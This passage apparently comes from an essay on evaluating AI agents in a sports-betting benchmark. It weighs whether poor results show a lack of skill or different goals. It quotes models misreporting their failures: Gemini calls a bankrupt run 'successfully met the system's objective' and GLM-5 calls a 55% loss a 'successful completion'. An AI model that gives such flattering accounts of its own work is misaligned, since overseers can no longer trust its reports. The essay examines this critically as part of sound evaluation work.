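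Grady and colleagues asked professionals from betting funds to draw up a 52-point scale for judging strategies, on which the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 26.5%. When they showed Opus the scale before it began, its score rose to 55% and its average return improved from −11.2% to −0.7%. Although this comes from only three runs, it is further evidence against the idea that Opus wanted something other than growth. If it had, advice on forecasting and staking probably wouldn't have changed its results. Giving it more than 30 research papers on sports betting didn't help.

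The scale awards two points for staking a fraction of the Kelly amount, one for the full amount and none for anything else. This built-in standard suits an agent with uncertain forecasts and an assigned goal of growth, but it would be unfair to Linda if she were betting for herself.

Most of these runs, then, show a lack of skill. The models made poor forecasts, didn't carry out their plans, and failed to notice that things were going wrong. The size of GPT-5.4's stakes is one of the few differences that could reasonably be attributed to caution.

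### Excusing every failure as a preference

Evaluators can also be too generous in attributing unusual preferences to an agent. They could say that Kimi K2.5 wanted to put nearly everything on Burnley against Luton, and that it enjoyed sending garbled commands. As with the twitching creature, nothing in the record of its behaviour can refute this, but the explanation doesn't predict anything else the model did. An agent that wanted to bet everything on Burnley would have had no use for a function that kept its stakes small, and it could have placed the bet deliberately.

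An excuse is more believable if it comes before the result and rules out some outcomes. Several models gave theirs afterwards. After going bankrupt in one run, Gemini concluded that it had "successfully met the system's objective", and GLM-5 called a run in which it was down 55% a "successful completion". If we accepted such statements as evidence of the models' goals, no result could count against them.

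Linda's defence is better because she can give it before the first round and because it rules out continuing to bet if the chance of winning fell to 45%.
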